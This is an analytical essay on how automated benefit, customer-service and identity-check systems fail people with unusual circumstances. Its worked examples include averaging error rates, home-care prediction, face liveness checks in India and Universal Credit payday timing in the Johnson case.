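# How automated customer service and eligibility systems fail atypical users

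## Atypical users and the systems that decide about them

Companies and public bodies use automated systems to answer requests from the public and to decide who receives a benefit, a refund, a loan or hours of care at home. Saving money is a large part of the reason. Florida's Department of Children and Family Services, for example, cut its workforce by 43% after automating public benefits, according to Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008). Supporters also say that software treats identical records identically and spares applicants visits to an office.

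Designers sensibly build these systems around the common case. But people whose pay, travel, body, speech or problem is unusual are more likely to get a wrong answer, and they often find it harder to get that answer corrected.

An atypical user is a person whose circumstances, body, speech or request differ from those that a system's designers planned for or that its training data contained. An edge case is a situation that a system rarely encounters and that its rules or training barely cover. Both terms depend on the system. Someone without a middle name, for example, is an edge case only for a form that requires one. The data scientist Hilary Mason told her Twitter readers that they did not "want to be an edge case in this future we are building". One worry is that better software can make things worse for atypical users, because the fewer people a system fails, the weaker the case looks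 for keeping staff to help them.

Atypical users and members of protected groups are overlapping but different sets of people. Members of a protected group share a trait, such as sex, race or disability, that the law forbids decision makers to hold against them. A person with a speech impairment may be hard for a phone system to understand and also have a claim under disability law. Other people are atypical in ways the law does not protect, such as a worker whose employer pays on an unusual date, or the American twins who could not get driving licences because the licensing office's software could not tell their photos apart.

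### Four kinds of system

A fixed rule is an instruction written in advance that gives the same output for the same recorded inputs. Such rules are older than the software that now runs them. Simon (1983), in *Legality, Bureaucracy, and Class in the Welfare System*, recalls one from the Massachusetts handbook for Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the largest cash assistance programme in the United States. To estimate monthly income, the caseworker averaged the applicant's three most recent weekly pay stubs and multiplied by 4.3, roughly the number of weeks in a month. This correctly gives $430 for someone who earns $100 every week. It also gives $430 for someone who earns $100 a week but works only three weeks a month, when the real figure is $300, and that person gets a smaller grant as a result. The error here is in the rule itself. A rule can also fail at intake, when the form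 has no place for a fact that matters. Citron adds that a reviewer cannot recover information that nobody recorded, so the mistake is hard to find on appeal.

Data matching compares records from different bodies to find people whose entries seem to conflict. An agency might compare the income a claimant declared with the income the tax office has on file. Unusual cases go wrong when the system treats a mismatch as proof. Two entries can disagree because someone lied, but also because one body logged a payment in a different month or merged the files of two people with similar names. American data-matching programs identify parents who supposedly owe child support and instruct state agencies to start collection proceedings. Citron reports that some of those parents owed nothing, never received a notice, and lost by default.

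A trained model is a program whose behaviour developers fit to past examples instead of writing it out by hand. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish models that imitate the judgements human staff used to make from models that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. Either kind can fail to learn unusual cases, because a situation that appears in few examples adds little to the total error that developers are trying to reduce. A model can be built to abstain, which means declining to decide cases it is uncertain about. Without abstention, it will score a person unlike anyone in its data as readily as it scores anyone else, so the failure may go unnoticed.

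A chat or phone agent is software that talks with customers in ordinary language and may also look up or change their records. A phone agent has to turn speech into text, work out what the caller wants, find the right answer or record, and then either close the conversation or escalate it, which means passing it to a person. It can fail at each of these steps. It can mishear an unfamiliar accent, or mistake a rare request for a similar common one and answer that. It can also fail to escalate, and the usual measure does little to reveal this. Operators often track containment, the share of contacts that end without reaching a member of staff, which includes callers who give up as well as those who are satisfied. Many operators put such an agent in front of fixed rules or a matching program, so what the agent misheard may be passed on as fact.

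### False flags, missed cases and the average

An eligibility system can make two kinds of error. It can mark an eligible person as ineligible or suspect (a false flag), or fail to mark someone it should have (a missed case). In systems that score people, the operator can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other, by moving the score at which a case counts as suspicious. The choice depends a good deal on which error gets the operator into trouble. In American welfare offices of the 1970s and 1980s, it was the missed case. According to the Institute for Research on Poverty's *Session 3*, a conference report from the 1980s, federal quality control watched for overpayment far more closely than for underpayment, and intake workers under that pressure might refuse an applicant rather than risk an error. Those workers were human clerks, but whoever sets the threshold in software can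 face the same incentive.

Accuracy, the figure operators quote most often, combines both types of error and all users. Suppose a system handles 10,000 people, 200 of them atypical, and gets 40% of the atypical cases and 3% of the rest wrong. Its overall accuracy would be about 96%.

| Users | Number | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| All others | 9,800 | 3% | 294 |
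| Everyone | 10,000 | 3.74% | 374 |

The operator can truthfully report 96.3% accuracy. The overall error rate is the average of each group's error rate, weighted by group size: 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0374. Because atypical users are only 2% of all users, their error rate has little effect on the overall rate. Even if the system got every one of their cases wrong, accuracy would still be about 95%.

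The weighting also affects what is worth fixing. Cutting the atypical error rate from 40% to 3% would prevent 74 errors, but cutting everyone else's from 3% to about 2.2% would prevent as many and may well be easier. An update could even raise the atypical error rate to 50% and still improve overall accuracy, from 96.3% to 97.0%, if it cut everyone else's error rate to 2%. Spot checks do not reliably catch this. A random sample of 500 decisions would include about ten atypical users, with four errors among them and some fifteen among everyone else, and a reviewer would have to know what the atypical users had in common to see a pattern.

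### How offices handled exceptions before

Before automation, exceptions went to staff who could depart from the standard outcome when a case called for it. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe this discretion in the Dutch student grants office. When a student's parents were small shopkeepers without proper accounts, an official estimated their income. Officials knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

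Caseworker discretion has a harsher record in the United States. Until the 1960s many states let caseworkers refuse benefits to a family whose home they judged unsuitable, and a "man-in-the-house" rule let them end a mother's benefits if they found another adult living with her, sometimes after an unannounced visit. Two people in the same position got different answers, often because of the official's prejudices, which is the basic complaint against discretion. Such discretion can also be hard to challenge. Citron cites the observation that when a caseworker talks someone out of applying, there is no decision to appeal.

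Rules and computers replaced much of caseworkers' discretion, in the United States partly because lawyers for the poor had campaigned for equal treatment. In the late 1960s and early 1970s most states consolidated their welfare grants into a uniform amount for each family size. Before that, Simon writes, a family without a washing machine might get money for laundry, a diabetic might get money for a special diet, and a mother whose cheque had been stolen might get a replacement. He remembers a woman with four children whose grant stopped because she could not produce a new enrolment letter from one of their schools. It was August and the school office was closed. She had supplied letters from all four schools three times in the previous six months. When she brought the missing letter, her caseworker said there was nothing she could do, and did not mention that a new application to another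 unit would have restored the grant at once. Simon concedes these are worst cases from his own practice, and he does not think the change was only for the worse.

Automation went further in the Netherlands, where by the early 1980s student grants officials mostly accepted or rejected what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, a person looked at an application only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis see gains in this kind of system, since officials no longer look out of the window to see which applicants came by car. They also cite research which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where software supported the whole decision. Most of the errors came where it supported only part of the decision and staff relied on it too heavily. However, Bovens and Zouridis worry about a new kind of arbitrariness, which they attribute to "excessive rigidity".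 The system leaves out the circumstances of the case, and so can reach an absurd result by following the law exactly. Judgement had also moved from the officials to the people who turned the law into code, and in at least one instance, the treatment of travel expenses, a court rejected their reading of the law.

Timothy Scott makes a similar complaint in a recent opinion piece on Connecticut's Department of Social Services. He imagines a disabled veteran whose upload of an income document freezes when his prepaid phone data runs out. A caseworker might once have kept the benefits going while the veteran sorted out the problem, but an automated eligibility system may record only that the document is missing.

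The shift from discretion to rules has not been steady. Diller (2000), in *The Revolution in Welfare Administration*, describes how front-line staff regained substantial discretion after the American welfare reform of 1996, though central authorities steered it towards the results they wanted. Automation does not always make officials stricter either. In *Automation and discretion*, a study of 549 Dutch inspectors, De Boer and Raaphorst (2023) found that automation reduced the discretion inspectors felt they had, but was associated with both more accommodating and more legalistic enforcement. Inspectors still meet the people they inspect, so the result may not apply to an office where no official sees the file.

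Citron's test for which decisions to automate seems about right. Software suits decisions in which consistency matters more than individual judgement, and people should make those in which an applicant may plead circumstances that nobody could have listed in advance. She would have the software prompt those people for their reasons, which partly answers the old complaint that officials decide on a whim.

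### Bias and arbitrary treatment

Bias against a group means that a system's errors or burdens fall more heavily on people who share a trait. European law distinguishes direct discrimination, where a decision maker treats someone differently because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages people who share such a trait. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) likewise bases its account of fairness on protected groups. But a system can also treat one person arbitrarily, whatever group they belong to. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, following the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, separate inconsistent decisions from decisions that lack a good reason, even if applied consistently. Software mostly removes the inconsistency. The rule applied to the Massachusetts employee who worked three weeks a month was consistent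 and had a good reason behind it, but that reason did not apply to her.

Scholars disagree about how much an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects. Creel and Hellman hold that an isolated arbitrary decision is not a moral concern unless some other right is at stake, and that the concern begins when the same decision shuts a person out on a large scale. This is plausible for private firms, since a rejected customer can often go elsewhere. The argument is weaker for a benefits office, because a rejected applicant has no other office to try. Public bodies also have a well-established duty not to act irrationally or arbitrarily, as Wachter (2022) notes in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*.

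People use "bias" for both problems partly because the word has two meanings. In statistics, an error is biased if it consistently goes in the same direction, whoever it affects. The pay-stub rule is biased in this sense against anyone who works three weeks a month. In ordinary and legal speech, bias means prejudice against a kind of person. Advocates also have a tactical reason to use the word. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that advocates often criticize a system for treating groups unequally because that is easier to argue than that nobody should use the system at all. A firm can then even out its results between groups without addressing the rest of the complaint.

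Arbitrary treatment of individuals can overlap with discrimination against groups. When several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular person, that person's result depends on which model the operator happened to pick. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports more of this disagreement in predictions about people whom its data labelled female, and argues that Canadian law should treat such a disparity as discrimination. However, *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) warns against concluding from one person's unfair treatment that the system is unfair to a group they belong to.

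A system can therefore treat atypical users very badly and still pass a fairness audit, which tests whether errors or burdens fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Suppose the 10,000 users are half men and half women, with 100 atypical users in each half. Both sexes then have an error rate of 3.74%, and the audit shows no difference. If 150 of the atypical users are women and 50 are men, the rates become 4.1% for women and 3.4% for men. The gap between the sexes is then less than one percentage point, while the gap between atypical users and everyone else is 37 percentage points.

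## Disabled people and models trained mostly on others

When developers train a model to keep its average error low, its errors on a small group have little effect on training, or on the accuracy figure an operator quotes. Many disabled people belong to such groups. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, an early paper from IBM's accessibility researchers, Trewin (2018) warned that the usual way of training improves results for typical cases at the expense of edge cases, and that disabled people are often edge cases in the data.

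### Fitting to the average

Suppose 98% of the people who apply for home care need 10 hours a week and 2% need 50. Suppose too that the application form has no question that would separate them, so a model has to predict one number, c, for everybody. Developers commonly measure error as the square of the gap between the prediction and the truth. The average squared error is then:

0.98 × (c − 10)² + 0.02 × (c − 50)²

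If 98% of applicants need 10 hours of help a week and 2% need 50, the single prediction with the lowest average squared error is the overall mean, 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 50 = 10.8 hours. The large group then gets 48 minutes a week more than it needs, and the small group gets 39.2 hours less. Each group's influence on the prediction is its share of applicants times its distance from the prediction, and the two influences balance at 10.8 hours (0.98 × 0.8 = 0.02 × 39.2). If the developers use absolute error instead of squared error, the best prediction is 10 hours, and the people who need 50 have no effect on it.

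Developers could instead minimize the error for the worst-served group. The answer would then be 30 hours, halfway between the two needs and 20 hours wrong for everyone.

| Prediction | What it minimises | Error for the 98% | Error for the 2% | Weekly hours for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Average gap | None | 40 too few | 100,000 |
| 10.8 | Average squared gap | 0.8 too many | 39.2 too few | 108,000 |
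| 30 | Worst group's error | 20 too many | 20 too few | 300,000 |

The applicants need 108,000 hours in total, so the 30-hour prediction costs nearly three times what a perfect system would and still leaves some people 20 hours short. However, squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, even though 20 hours too many wastes money and 39 hours too few could leave someone in bed all day.

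Better records would help far more than a different target. If a question on the form identified the 2%, a model could predict 10 hours for one group and 50 for the other and make no errors. But a model may still fail to learn from rare facts. Such a question reduces the average squared error by p(1 − p)d², where p is the small group's share and d is the difference in need. Here the reduction is 0.02 × 0.98 × 40² = 31.4. For a condition that affects one applicant in 1,000 and adds 10 hours, it is only about 0.1, the same as for a question that splits all applicants into two halves whose needs differ by 38 minutes. Developers often limit a model's complexity to stop it fitting quirks of the data, and such a limit is as likely to exclude the question about the condition as the other one. Trewin adds that developers often treat outlying records as noise and disregard them.

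### Thin data and departing users

Even a model that can tell the groups apart has to estimate the small group's needs from fewer people. The standard error of an average, which measures how far it typically strays from the true figure by chance, is σ/√n, where σ is the spread of individual needs and n is the number of people. If 10,000 records cover 9,800 people in the large group and 200 in the small one, and the spread is 5 hours in both, the standard error is about 3 minutes for the large group and about 21 minutes for the small one, which is seven times as large but still tolerable.

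However, those 200 people may have little in common. If they have 20 different conditions, with ten people per condition, the standard error for each condition is about 95 minutes. Each condition then accounts for one record in 1,000, so an agency that collected more records from everyone would need 9.8 million to reduce each standard error to 3 minutes.

Atypical users' share of the training data can also shrink over time. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models a service whose developers keep retraining on whoever still uses it. In each round newcomers arrive and some users leave, with more leaving from groups that have higher error rates. In the simplest version, the share of a group that leaves equals its error rate R, so a group that gains b newcomers each round settles at a size of b/R. If atypical people are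 2% of newcomers, and the error rates are the ones used earlier (40% for atypical users and 3% for everyone else), they end up as about one user in 650. That calculation holds the error rates fixed, but a model retrained on so few atypical users would probably serve them even worse.

Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a simulation with two groups of equal size and similar accuracy. By chance, one group had slightly fewer examples. Retraining then favoured the other group, and on most runs the first group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds. This result is theoretical, and it applies better to a phone app than to a benefits office, whose claimants have nowhere else to go. But claimants do give up, and an agency that trained only on completed claims would lose their records in much the same way.

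### Rare examples and memorisation

Limiting a model's complexity reduces its accuracy on rare cases, and Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, worked out how large the loss can be. Feldman says a model memorises an example if it gets that example right after training on it and probably would not have done so otherwise. Feldman measures memorisation as the chance of a right answer after training on all the data, minus the chance after training on the same data without that example.

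Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, a few common and most rare, a pattern statisticians call a long tail. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about one case in n, more people from it will probably turn up, and a model that memorised the single example will do better on them. Other single examples come from subpopulations so rare that memorising them brings almost no benefit. No algorithm can tell from one example which kind it has, so it has to memorise both kinds to do well on the cases that will recur.

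The effect can be large. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common is a tenth as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. An algorithm that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common answers.

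An applicant with an unusual combination of impairments may well be one of these single examples. The model can help the next such applicant only if it retains what it learned from this one, including any mistake a caseworker made. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports that memorising wrong labels can hurt a model when the data contain many of them, and that some of the theory may not fully carry over to typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare features can help a model deal with new combinations of them, which would matter to people with more than one disability.

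### Scattered needs

Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto and chairs the committee behind Canada's accessibility standard for AI, has a more basic objection to data as a remedy. For several decades she has asked people she meets what they need to thrive and participate fully. In *The tyranny of the average*, published in University Affairs, she describes the plot of their answers as a "human starburst". About 80% of the points sit in the central 20% of the space, and the other 20% are spread over the remaining 80%, making them about a sixteenth as dense. Disabled people's needs lie mostly at the edge, far from the average and from each other.

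*Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (Treviranus, 2024) concludes that a model would favor the average even with full and fair proportional representation. The home care example supports this, since the 2% had exactly their proportional share of the data and still came out 39 hours short. But Treviranus goes too far in saying that statistical conclusions hold only for the average. A model can predict well for unusual people if its inputs record what makes them unusual and its training data include enough similar cases. Her plot also comes from people she happened to meet, so its 80/20 split is a rough picture of how needs are distributed, not a measurement of any population.

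The stronger part of her argument is that disabled people do not form one cluster of similar cases from which an agency could collect more examples. A record of one person's needs may reveal little about the next person's. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-wrote, describes a wheelchair user who pushes backwards with their feet. A self-driving car has to recognise that person, and thousands of pictures of people wheeling themselves forwards might not help much. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft research agenda, raises a similar risk for researchers to test, which is that current techniques might overlook disabled people as outliers even when the training data include them.

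Some evidence comes from software that scores online comments for abuse. *Centering the Margins* (2023) used a statistical method to find comments about people whose demographic traits were far from the norm. The models' mean squared error was up to 70.4% higher for these comments than for the rest. Sorting comments this way also often revealed greater harm, to a larger set of people, than the usual demographic breakdowns.

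Standard fairness tests also work less well when people's needs vary widely. Trewin imagines 1,000 people, 50 of them disabled, applying for a job with 20 interviews on offer. Under a test of equal selection rates, about one disabled applicant should get an interview. Suppose five of the 50 use screen readers or magnifiers, the online test works badly with those tools, and the model treats slow answers as a lack of skill. All five will probably miss out, yet the employer can pass the fairness test by interviewing one of the other 45. Trewin sees some promise in comparing individuals with similar qualifications, because nobody has to disclose a disability. But somebody has to define "similar", and a definition that includes the time taken would bring back the same bias.

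### More data, heavier weights and privacy

More training data can still help when an underserved group is fairly uniform and easy to find. After researchers showed that commercial face analysis made far more errors on black women than on white men, IBM rebalanced its training data and, according to Trewin, cut the disparity roughly tenfold. Trewin doubts that rebalancing can work as well across the many kinds and degrees of disability, but suggests specialised models for known groups, such as one trained on deaf people's speech.

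Developers can also change how much each example counts in training. If they know which group each example belongs to, they can minimise the error of the worst-served group, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. In the home care example, it produces the 30-hour prediction. A milder version gives rare examples extra weight. If the 2% get a share w of the total weight, the prediction becomes 10 + 40w, so a share of one tenth gives 14 hours. Neither method can supply a fact that the form left out, so in this example weighting only changes how the error is divided between the groups. Weighting is more useful when the records do separate the groups and training would otherwise neglect the difference.

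Hashimoto and colleagues devised a version for developers who do not know the groups. It ignores every example whose error is below a threshold and counts each of the others by the square of the amount above it, so the people a model serves worst gain influence regardless of what they have in common. They tested it on software that suggests the next word in a tweet. A thousand online workers retyped tweets in either African-American or standard American English, with suggestions from a model trained in either the ordinary way or the new way. For the African-American tweets, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the software from 70% to 85%. Scores for the standard English tweets fell slightly.

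That is a useful gain with a small drawback, but it came from a low-stakes task. Hashimoto and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, partly because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination. The method may also give extra weight to mistakes, because a batch of corrupt records can look much like a badly served minority. Feldman's argument suggests that this problem is hard to avoid.

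Collecting more data also puts the people it describes at risk. Trewin cites a field study in which mentioning a disability in a job application cut positive replies from employers by 26%, although the disability was unlikely to affect the work. The disability rights scholar Philippa Duell-Piening, in Verfassungsblog's *The Limits of Representation* (2026), argues that rare records are more exposed than ordinary ones. Someone may be able to extract them from a trained model, or identify a person from a few linked facts such as disability, migration background and sexual orientation. An agency may also require people to disclose such facts to get an essential service.

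These risks make the problem hard to solve with data alone, because memorising a rare record helps a model serve similar people but also exposes the person the record describes. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can affect a model, reduces this exposure but also reduces accuracy. Feldman cites a test on photographs of house numbers in which accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.7%, and the theory implies that accuracy falls more for small groups.

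Duell-Piening concludes that regulators should not treat more disability data as a proven solution. That seems like the right rule for governments, but a group that volunteers its recordings to improve a speech recogniser is in a very different position from claimants who must fill in a form.

### Curb ramps in nine cities

The geographer Shiloh Deitz examined whether errors on unusual cases follow a pattern that better data could fix. Deitz used two machine learning models in nine American cities to fill gaps in records of curb ramps, the sloped cuts in the pavement edge that let wheelchair users cross a road. The models were up to 88% accurate, but accuracy varied from place to place, sometimes for expected reasons and sometimes not. Deitz compared a sample of the unexpected errors with aerial and street-level images and found no clear pattern.

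Deitz calls this outlier bias and thinks larger models and datasets would improve accuracy only slightly. In the abstract of *Outlier bias*, Deitz also raises concerns about vehicles and delivery robots that have failed to recognise wheelchair users and people walking with service animals. If the errors really have no pattern, an agency cannot fix them by finding the neglected group and collecting more examples of it.

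Newer work suggests that Deitz was too pessimistic about scale, at least for curb ramps. *RampNet* (2025) used cities' open records to label street-level images automatically, which produced the largest dataset of its kind. The resulting detector scored 0.924 on average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds more of the real ramps and marks fewer false ones. This was close to human performance and well above earlier systems.

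The remaining errors could still matter a good deal to a wheelchair user, who may need the data to be right for a whole route. The RampNet dataset captures 92.5% of ramps. If the missing ones were spread at random, only 46% of routes that depend on ten ramps would have all ten in the dataset.

### Face checks and facial difference

Banks, phone makers and border agencies increasingly use a face as proof of identity. The system first has to accept the image as a usable face. Many systems then run a liveness check, to confirm that the camera is seeing a living person and not a photograph or mask, and compare the face with a stored picture. Che (2026) points out in *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* that accurate comparison does not help people whose faces the system never accepts.

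Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack, went to a branch of India's ICICI Bank in July 2023 to open an account. According to NDTV, staff insisted that she blink for a "live photograph", which her injuries made impossible. She and other survivors went to court, which heard their case together with that of a blind man who could not complete similar checks. The regulators' replies, summarised in the Supreme Court of India's *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others* (2025), show how a rule can become stricter in practice. The central bank said that its rules did not require blinking and that an official on a video call could check that the customer was a live person by asking varied questions. The telecoms department also denied that blinking was compulsory. It had ended paper identity checks for SIM cards from January 2024, and restored them for disabled customers that March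 after Prasun complained.

The court ruled for the petitioners on 30 April 2025. It ordered the central bank to have firms offer other ways of proving liveness, and told the authorities to keep paper checks available and to let a named officer override automated rejections. In August the Reserve Bank of India (2025) amended its rules to bar liveness checks from excluding people with special needs and to require an official to record the reasons for any rejection. By January 2026, Che reports, the regulator for housing finance companies was passing on the instruction. Che also asks what customers will find when they open the app, which the rule change alone does not show.

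Blink tests also shut out people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that paralyses muscles in the face. Face Equality International's *Facial recognition and the facial difference community* reports a survey that the campaign group launched in late 2024. Among respondents who had tried passport e-gates, 58% said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. The figure was about 46% for bank and similar secure apps and 38% for unlocking a phone. Che puts the number of usable responses at 60, from people who chose to take part, so the survey cannot show how often these systems fail people with facial differences in general, but it does show several ways they fail. One person with a small, receding jaw could not register their face on a Google Pixel 9 because the phone kept telling them to raise their chin. Another found that recognition worked less well at different stages of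 healing.

The tests that vendors quote reveal little about such users. Che notes that iProov, a company that checks liveness by shining coloured light on the face, won industry certification in 2024 with a laboratory false rejection rate of 0.14%, and that the certificate gives no separate result for people with facial differences. The software could have a rate that low and still always reject people with a rare facial difference.

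A rejected person's options depend on who runs the check. The Pixel owner used a fingerprint or a code. Apple lets iPhone owners set up Face ID without moving their head, and turn off the requirement to look at the screen with open eyes, which makes it somewhat less secure. Login.gov, the American government's sign-in service, offers in-person identity checks. Travellers whom an e-gate rejects can go to a border officer, though one respondent dreaded this because officers tended to comment on their face.

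Banks were less predictable. One customer got back into their account only after the bank contacted its head office to switch off face recognition. Another, whose phone recognised them without trouble, could not make transfers because the bank's app required its own scan. A third had given up trying to use face recognition, could not use fingerprints either, and feared that a face scan would one day be the only way to bank independently. Interface notes that the alternatives can be more cumbersome and that the extra administration takes an emotional toll.

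The Indian court's order is meant to spare customers some of that effort. It requires forms to record the type and percentage of a customer's disability, so that firms can provide suitable service. A customer who prefers not to disclose this may still have to explain the problem each time a check fails.

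## Irregular pay and fixed calculation periods: Universal Credit and Robodebt

Fixed rules can also fail people, sometimes because of something as minor as the date of their payday. Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, counted each wage in the month it arrived. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, spread a year's wages evenly across the year. Both methods give the right answer for most people with a steady wage, but they cost other people a good deal of money.

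### How Universal Credit counts wages

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) calculates Universal Credit one month at a time. Each month, called an assessment period, starts on the day the person first claimed, so someone who claimed on the 15th has periods that run from the 15th to the 14th. The software works out the household's maximum award, which depends on things like rent and children, and deducts part of the household's earnings. Employers report wages to the tax authority, HMRC, which passes the figures to the DWP. Most employees therefore never have to declare their pay, and no official has to look at it.

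Parents and people with limited capability for work can earn up to a work allowance before the deductions begin. In 2020 this allowance was £292 a month for people whose award included help with housing costs. The department deducted 63p for every pound they earned above that.

Universal Credit's monthly assessment works well if one wage arrives in every period. However, many employers pay on the last working day of the month, which falls early when the month ends on a weekend or bank holiday. Suppose a claimant's assessment period runs from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. In 2018, such an employer would have paid them on Thursday 31 May and on Friday 29 June, because 30 June was a Saturday. Both wages fell in the period from 31 May to 29 June. The next period ended on 30 July, a day before the July wage, so it contained no wages.

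The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) sets out such a claimant's wages for 2018. Of the 12 assessment periods, four contained no wages, three contained two, and only five contained one.

### Danielle Johnson's award

Danielle Johnson, a single mother, worked as a school dinner lady in term time only. The school spread her pay over the year, so she received £472 every month. On her Jobcentre's advice, she claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, the day before she started the job. Her assessment period therefore started on the last day of the month, and her employer paid her on the last working day.

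Her maximum award was about £950 a month. At the 2020 rates, her award depended on the number of wages in the period as follows:

| Wages in the period | Earnings | Earnings above the allowance | Deduction at 63% | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | £472 | £180 | £113.40 | £836.60 |
| Two | £944 | £652 | £410.76 | £539.24 |
| None | £0 | £0 | £0 | £950.00 |

Johnson receives £1,489.24 of benefit over a double-pay month and a no-pay month, compared with £1,673.20 over two normal months. The £183.96 she loses each time is 63% of the £292 allowance. She loses it because she can set only one allowance against two wages in the double-pay month and cannot carry forward the unused allowance from the no-pay month.

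Four no-pay months in a year, as in 2018, would cost her about £736 at these rates. The four missed allowances of £292 add up to £1,168, but the allowance is an amount of earnings, and a claimant who misses out on it loses only 63% of its value in benefit. The allowance was £192 when Johnson brought her case, so each one she lost cost her about £121, and four cost £484. This fits her evidence that she was losing about £500 a year, which she told the court she needed "to meet our minimum outgoings."

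The month-to-month swings in payments did further damage. Three other single mothers brought similar claims. One of them, Claire Woods, received £64.91 for a period with two wages and £1,281.19 for a period with none. Erin Barrett, a healthcare assistant at York Hospital, said that in nine months the system had never counted exactly one wage for her in a period. She fell about £1,800 behind with her rent, relied on a food bank, and attempted suicide twice.

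A claimant could do little about the problem once it had started. Woods closed her claim and opened a new one, but she kept her old dates under the rules because she had been off the benefit for no more than six months. Barrett and Katie Stewart, the fourth claimant, asked their employers for a different payday, but both employers refused to run a separate payroll for a few people. Stewart began asking prospective employers when they paid their staff. Woods turned down a promotion, and put off a career in occupational therapy because the National Health Service paid on the last working day of the month. She took a secretarial job at a livestock auction house instead because it would pay her in the first week. Her sister, whose assessment period started on the 15th, did not have the problem.

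### The argument for clear lines

The government conceded in court that the effect on the four women was arbitrary and that no policy lay behind it. It argued that a benefit on this scale needs simple rules and clear inputs, that any cutoff will disadvantage somebody, and that an exception for one group invites claims from others. The rule about wages also had to cover people who receive commission and tradesmen who get a lump sum at the end of a job. An official would need to examine the work behind each of those payments to decide which month it belonged to.

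Automation strengthened the DWP's case against changing how the system handled assessment periods. The DWP said its software could respond to a change in earnings within days and saved administrative costs, leaving more money for benefits. By September 2018 the system had cost £1.3 billion, and officials expected to spend another £1 billion. One official said that changing how it handled assessment periods would mean a complete rebuild, costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. Another put the minimum cost of a new calculator at about £7.35 million, not counting the savings lost through delay. Staff could correct cases by hand, but each correction would take about an hour and a half and carry a higher risk of error.

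The smaller figure, £7.35 million, is not very large compared with the harm. Spread over the 85,000 claimants the Court of Appeal thought might be affected, it comes to about £86 each, less than half of what Johnson would lose from one badly timed payday at 2020 rates. Correcting 85,000 cases once by hand would take 127,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for 80 people.

The Court of Appeal accepted much of the government's argument, including its case for reading the regulations as a clear rule. In 2019 the High Court had ruled for the women by reading the regulations flexibly, so that officials could adjust earnings that did not really relate to the period in which they were received. The Court of Appeal rejected this reading in June 2020, "with some reluctance", because it gave no guidance on when an adjustment was due and would have required officials to consider every case involving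 commission or a lump sum.

However, the court held that it was irrational for the minister to refuse to add an exception. Lady Justice Rose, who gave the main judgment, agreed that a benefit needs some hard lines, such as a minimum age of 18. But she considered this case different, because weekends changed how a regular salary was counted from month to month, and those changes could be predicted years ahead. The regulations already had exceptions for other purposes, including one that let officials create a short assessment period when a successful appeal would otherwise have left a claimant with two sets of dates. The rule also discouraged people from working, although the benefit was meant to encourage it. In her view, the difficulty of helping people with truly irregular incomes did not justify refusing to help people with regular ones.

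Rose's proposed exception was itself a fixed rule. If a claimant's payday coincided with the end of the assessment period, and two roughly equal wages arrived in one period, the software would move the second into the next period. This seems to me the best answer to the government's argument, because a system can have many clear rules, and a computer can apply a narrow exception as consistently as the main rule. The argument does support caution about exceptions that need somebody's judgement every month.

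The court's evidence also shows how the problem arose. A DWP witness said that pay could not move between assessment periods if employers reported the contractual payday, even when they paid early. HMRC's guidance told employers to report that date, but these women's employers evidently had not. The guidance also might not have helped people whose contracts specified the last working day. In 2012, a minister favoured letting people with monthly pay align their assessment period with their payday, but the department dropped the idea after further work. Nothing in the papers showed that anyone had raised the weekend problem with ministers.

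### The rule change and the dispute over past awards

The government did not appeal, and new regulations took effect on 16 November 2020. They let the Department for Work and Pensions move a monthly wage to a different assessment period to keep a regular pattern. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), the department said that it expected no significant impact on the public sector and that the issue affected less than 1% of working claimants. That is hard to reconcile with the court's figure of 85,000, which would have been about 2.6% of the working households expected on the benefit once it was fully in place. However, the court described its figure only as possible, and the memorandum does not show how the department calculated its own.

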